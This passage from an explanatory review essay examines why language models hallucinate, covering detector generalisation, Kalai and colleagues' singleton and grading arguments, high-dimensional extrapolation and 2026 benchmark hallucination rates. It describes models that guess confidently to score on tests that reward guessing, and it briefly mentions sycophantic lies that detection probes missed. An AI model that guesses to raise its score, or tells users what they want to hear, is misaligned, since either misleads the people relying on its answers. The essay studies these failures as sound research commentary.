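A trained detector can itself fail on unfamiliar data. Farquhar and colleagues found that a probe got worse when they trained it on one question set and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples.

How much a probe's score drops depends on what changes. Switching to another model seems to matter little. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on one model's text and tested them on other models' text, and the scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model scores. Detectors can also work on new question sets. The detector in *DRIFT* (2026), which reads both question and answer, mostly scored 0.75 to 0.93 on sets it had not trained on.

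A change of subject often hurts detection more. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) selected individual neurons that predicted hallucination and got an AUROC of 0.783 within a subject but 0.563 across subjects. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trained detectors on general questions and tested them on biomedical ones. Probes that used only the answer got much worse, while a method that also used the question scored at least 0.10 higher than the best of these probes.

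How well a probe detects falsehoods also depends on the kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and they transferred well between several kinds. But these probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so the activations contained the necessary information.

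Even a detector that ranks answers well needs a threshold, and a threshold that works on one subject may fail on another. In *HalluScan* (2026), 186 of 200 answers to scientific questions were hallucinations, compared with 5 of 200 answers to commonsense questions. If a detector flagged 80% of hallucinations and 20% of right answers in both sets, about 98% of its warnings on the scientific questions would be justified. On the commonsense questions, it would flag 4 hallucinations and 39 right answers, so only about 9% of its warnings would be justified. Fine-tuned detectors can also carry over the hallucination rate of their training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on data with few hallucinations and then detected too few in other data.

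### Confident errors about known facts

There is good evidence for a limited version of the claim that language models "know what they don't know". Pretrained models are well calibrated on familiar kinds of question, and Ferrando and colleagues found features inside models that respond to unknown names. Both findings suggest that a model can often detect when it lacks information.

Simhi and colleagues studied errors that don't come from such a gap. They counted a fact as known only if the model gave the right answer in all six attempts, then added a preamble such as the one about a school project. In about 20% of the resulting errors for each model, the first token of the answer had a probability of at least 0.5 with the pretrained Mistral model and at least 0.9 with the instruction-tuned version. Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights was as certain of its errors as the version with 9 billion,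 or slightly more so.

The same high-certainty errors recurred more often than chance would predict when Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different preamble, about two students called Alice and Bob. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on trivia questions, 36% of the high-certainty errors that occurred with either preamble occurred with both, compared with an overlap of 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. Because the model was highly certain of these wrong answers, methods that reject uncertain answers left many of them in place. The method that measured agreement among samples missed the most.

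Semantic entropy could catch some of these errors if the answers were sampled from differently worded prompts, an extension that Farquhar and colleagues suggest. Suppose a model names Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book in all ten answers when the prompt has no preamble, and J.K. Rowling in all ten when it has one. The entropy is 0 for each prompt but 0.69 across all twenty answers. Rewording should reveal more in chat models than in pretrained ones, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive to paraphrase than the base version.

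Comparing a model's answers works only if some wording leads it to a different answer. On the specialist medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B often gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, and agreement had an AUROC of just 0.522. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training models so that their samples agree when they are right and not when they are wrong. Chakrabarti found that a model's uncertainty falls back towards normal soon after a fabrication, so in long answers the warning may also be brief.

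### Checks from outside the model

A model that gives the same answer ten times gets the same agreement score whether the answer is right or wrong, so telling which it is takes other evidence. Retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the prompt, can supply facts that the model lacks or has learned wrongly. When She et al. gave Qwen2.5-32B five documents with every specialist question, its accuracy rose from 14.8% to 26.0%. The model's confidence had not usefully indicated which questions needed the documents, so they recommend retrieving every time if nobody has tested the model's calibration on that kind of question.

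However, retrieval lowered accuracy on the general health and biology questions from 80.8% to 79.4%. Even with the retrieved documents, the model got about three-quarters of the specialist questions wrong, perhaps partly because the documents came from material for the licensing exam.

A second model can catch errors that the first makes consistently, provided it doesn't make them too. If both learned the same misconception from the web, the second won't catch it. A second model is more reliable when it can compare a text with its source, as with a summary or a translation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) has a separate "observer" model read the text and trains a probe on the observer's activations. Probes trained only on RAGTruth scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's answers to questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries too. Distribution shift can therefore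 make the checker less accurate as well.

Some claims can be checked without a second model. For example, GPT-4 gave a false multiplication to support its wrong answer about a prime number, and anyone with a calculator could have found the error.

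## How much hallucination is due to distribution shift

To explain hallucination by distribution shift is to accept three premises:

1. Neural networks are unreliable on inputs that differ from their training data.
2. Hallucinated answers come from such inputs.
3. A network that writes text turns this unreliability into fluent sentences.

There is plenty of evidence from image classifiers, translation systems and speech recognisers that networks are unreliable under shift. Language models can also write fluently about subjects on which they have almost no information, and sometimes add further errors that support the first. It is more doubtful that shifted inputs cause hallucinated answers. The evidence for this is strong in translation. Müller and colleagues' neural system hallucinated in 2% of medical translations, the kind it was trained on, and in 35% of the others, so the change of domain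 accounts for about 94% of the hallucinations outside medicine. For factual questions, there is a rival explanation that doesn't involve shift.

### Errors under ideal conditions

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors and that later prompts come from the same distribution as those in training, which are far better conditions than real ones. They prove that even then, a pretrained model will produce falsehoods if it can't tell true statements from false ones.

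The proof compares writing with sorting. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the statements to sort are draws from the training text, which are all valid, and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can do the sorting. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

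$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly and δ measures miscalibration.

A model can sort statements wrongly in two ways, and both lead it to write errors. It may give an error a probability above 1/|E|, and it will then write that error more often than that. Or it may give valid statements too little probability. When errors greatly outnumber valid statements, most of the missing probability goes to errors.

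Suppose a model must give the birthday of someone whose birthday never appeared in its training data, and it can answer only with a date. Its best option is to give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, set by the 364 wrong dates, so the model sorts every date as an error. It is mistaken only about the right date, which makes the sorting error one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model does name a wrong date 99.7% of the time.

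The δ term matters because a model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it rates above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. This gap is large for a model that always abstains, but pretraining tends to close it, just as it tends to remove the miscalibration that Nakkiran and colleagues studied.

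Kalai and colleagues disagree with other writers who have argued that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would be a very poor model of ordinary text.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the chance of encountering something new from the number of things seen only once. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. The same method can be used to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact that was not in its training data.

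Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nothing else in the data helps to predict. In their model, each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The singleton rate sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. If 100 examples cover 20 people once each and eight people ten times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people are singletons. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of any pretrained model satisfies

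$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear once, we should expect errors on roughly a fifth of birthday questions or more. (The bound needs a lot of data. With 10,000 examples, the term with N alone is 0.90, so the bound tells us nothing.)

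The errors this argument predicts are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The model may have memorised every singleton, and the singletons only indicate how often those unseen people will come up. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate, so for arbitrary facts the estimate is close to the best a calibrated model can do.

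### Tests that reward guessing

Further training can teach a model to abstain, so the singleton argument doesn't explain why finished products still invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could still score an abstention lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

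"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions of the main benchmarks and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so a guess with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and abstaining, which scores zero, is better. The paper recommends changing the established tests because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence while many others reward guessing. Search tools don't remove the incentive, since under the usual scoring a guess still raises the expected score when a search finds nothing.

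The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is sound, but a survey of ten benchmarks can't show how much grading changes models. Better evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, whose small models learned to guess or abstain depending on the penalty for abstaining. Developers can also reward abstention in training even if outside testers still count right answers, so pressure from public tests is only part of the explanation.

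Distribution shift has a minor place in this account. Kalai and colleagues list it as an additional factor, along with problems too hard to compute and falsehoods in the training text. For example, a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be unlike most training text and lead some models to a wrong answer. They also consider shift as an explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts, the model answered either two or three. But a reasoning model from the same company counted correctly by spelling the word out, so they think DeepSeek-V3 failed because it was bad at the task, not because of shift.

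### Where the theory fits badly

The lower bound applies to pretrained models, and later training often makes them less calibrated, so the bound doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for the assistants people use. It also depends on facts being independent. Birthdays are nearly independent, but a name can suggest a nationality or a rough decade of birth, and a model that learns such patterns will do better than chance.

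The singleton argument doesn't cover some errors reported elsewhere, such as the confident errors about known facts that Simhi and colleagues recorded. Kaplan and colleagues also found interference between invented and real place names, which doesn't fit the argument because learning one fact couldn't damage another if every fact were independent.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some simplifications in their theory. It counts a biography as an error whether it contains one false statement or fifty. It also doesn't cover questions that are ambiguous without further context, such as a question about phones from someone who means landlines.

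### Rare questions and shifted questions

The shift explanation covers questions about obscure people only if those questions are out-of-distribution, which depends on what they are compared with. A distribution includes its rare cases, and pages about little-known engineers are an infrequent but ordinary part of web text. Compared with web text, a question about such an engineer is therefore a draw from the long tail of the same distribution.

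A distribution shift occurs if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions about famous people wrong and 60% of questions about obscure ones. If obscure people make up a tenth of the questions, the overall error rate is 6.9%. If they make up half, it is 30.5%. The shift more than quadruples the overall error rate, but it doesn't change how the model handles any single question, and the error rate on obscure people is 60% in both cases.

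The shift explanation can be made true by definition in two ways. One is to count a question as shifted if its form differs from most pretraining text. Every hallucination then comes from a shifted input, but so do most right answers, so shift doesn't explain why the model fails on only some questions. The other is to call a question "unfamiliar" whenever the model fails on it, in which case the explanation only repeats that the model failed.

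To separate the explanations, one has to vary the wording and the fact independently:

| | Ordinary wording | Unusual wording or irrelevant additions |
|---|---|---|
| Fact that the model gives reliably | Few errors on either account | Errors point to shift |
| Fact rare or absent in the training data | Errors point to missing information | Errors could come from either |

The school-project preamble from Simhi and colleagues belongs at the top right. The model answered correctly without the preamble, so missing information can't be the cause of its errors with it. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai belong at the bottom left. The question was already short and plain, and rewording it would not supply the date.

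Each explanation therefore accounts for some hallucinations. We can't use the preamble experiment to estimate how common hallucinations from distribution shift are in everyday use, because the researchers tested only questions the model could answer and chose preambles that might mislead it. A better method would be to collect a sample of real hallucinations and ask the model each question again in several plain wordings. If it then answered correctly, the original wording caused the hallucination.

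### Does "outside" mean anything in high dimensions?

People discussing distribution shift often treat the training data as a region, and assume that interpolating inside it is safe and extrapolating outside it is risky. They usually define this region as the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training example. For examples on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest. Any input inside the hull is a weighted average of training examples.

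Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, almost no new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples with 1,000 independent features each, and a new example is drawn from the same distribution. For any one feature, the new example has a 2/1,001 chance of falling outside the range of the training examples. The chance that this happens for at least one feature is about 86%, and a single such feature puts the example outside the hull, even though there is no distribution shift.

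For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed to enclose a new one grows like $2^{d/2}/d$. At d = 100, this is about 11 trillion. Real pictures might be simpler than random points, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested the internal features of an image network pretrained on ImageNet, using only a few of the 512 features for each picture at a time. The table gives the share of test pictures inside the hull of the training pictures.

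| Numbers used | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

With all 512 dimensions, practically every test picture is outside the convex hull of the training data, including the ones that networks classify correctly. Being outside the hull is therefore almost useless for predicting errors. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also argues that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even without a distribution shift.

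How far an input lies outside the convex hull of the training data may matter more than whether it lies outside at all. According to *Over-parameterization* (2022), all test images fall outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that extrapolation can also be safe, under the right mathematical conditions, for certain functions of very many variables. It finds that requiring stability slows the fall in error relatively less for these functions than in one dimension, where the error then falls much more slowly than exponentially.

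Distribution shift is still a meaningful concept, because it is a difference between two distributions, and measures such as Kang and colleagues' OOD score don't depend on a hull. But "outside the training data" means almost nothing for a single prompt to a language model, because almost any prompt of a few dozen words is a new combination of familiar parts.

### How often current models guess

If missing facts and grading are as important as Kalai and colleagues think, the training that teaches a model when to abstain should make a large difference. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent testing firm, measures this directly. It defines the hallucination rate as

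$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 90 wrong and declines ten has a rate of 90%. One that gets 100 right, gets 90 wrong and declines 810 has a rate of 10%, although nearly half of the answers it gives are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test. It presumably couldn't answer many of the questions correctly and declined nearly all of those.

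The leading models' hallucination rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both from Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the list, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the description of the scale, it got 22% wrong and its hallucination rate was about 69%.

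Lowering the hallucination rate can also reduce the number of right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Per hundred questions, it gave nine fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1.

These models all faced the same questions, and the most accurate was also the most likely to guess. Training choices probably explain this, since neither a shift in the questions nor a lack of knowledge easily can. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for that model in late 2025, and its *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a rate 38 points lower for the successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 4% for Gemini 4 Argon isn't strictly comparable because the test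 has since changed, but the rate has clearly fallen. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to say which step lowered it.

This test is graded much as Kalai and colleagues asked. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a similar reason for creating it, that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. It makes an exception for work such as coding, where a failed attempt can still be useful. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index of model ability now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on the test and 5% to the absence of hallucination. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 64% right with a hallucination rate of 100%, which adds 6.4 points to the index. If it abstains instead, it gets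 60% right with a hallucination rate of zero, which adds 11 points. But several other tests in the index are still pass-or-fail.

Hallucination rates from different tests shouldn't be compared. OpenAI's own evaluation gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2%, close to Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, but the two figures come from different tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered its figure to 2% within hours of publishing it.

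### A lasting limit?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that failure outside the training data is built into neural networks. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he calls it the outlier problem and traces the idea to experiments with small networks that he published in 1998. The networks generalised slightly beyond their examples and then made absurd errors on very simple problems.

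The strongest form of the argument is about rules. An English speaker who hears the invented verb "outgorbachev" can form the past tense at once, because "add -ed" applies to any verb. A network adjusts its weights to fit particular examples, and nothing in that process requires what it learns to hold beyond them. More data widens the range of cases covered, but new cases keep arising outside it. Marcus's example is a crash in which a driverless system encountered an overturned double trailer. A person can avoid a large object in the road without ever having seen an overturned trailer. Marcus concludes that artificial general intelligence isn't near, and he favours hybrids that combine networks with explicit rules.

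Much of the evidence on brittleness supports him. Nothing in the training data of Geirhos and colleagues' networks favored shape over position, and small changes to a word problem, like those of Nezhurina et al., still make fairly recent models fail. But evidence from 2026 counts against his stronger prediction, that these techniques will fail on anything far enough from their examples. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The training data contained no proof for the models to imitate. One can reply that each step resembled steps in known proofs, so the proofs as a whole were never far from the training data. But then distance has to be judged by whether the model succeeds,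 and no result could disprove the prediction.

Results on new kinds of puzzle also count against the strong claim, though less clearly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI built around it and 62.7% with the test's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Even the lower score is hard to explain if models generally can't handle new situations, but the 37-point gap suggests that their ability to do so isn't very robust.

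Unreliability also matters unusually little in mathematics, because proofs can be checked. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so a model could fail many times and still deliver a correct proof, whereas a driver gets only one attempt. Lean also works by explicit rules, so a model paired with it is something like the hybrid that Marcus recommends. Without such a check, the same model can be both brilliant and obtuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

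Neither side of this dispute helps much with the birthdays. The rule "add -ed" works on a verb nobody has heard before, but no rule can be used to derive a stranger's date of birth from their name. A system without that date has to look it up or leave the question unanswered, however well it extrapolates.
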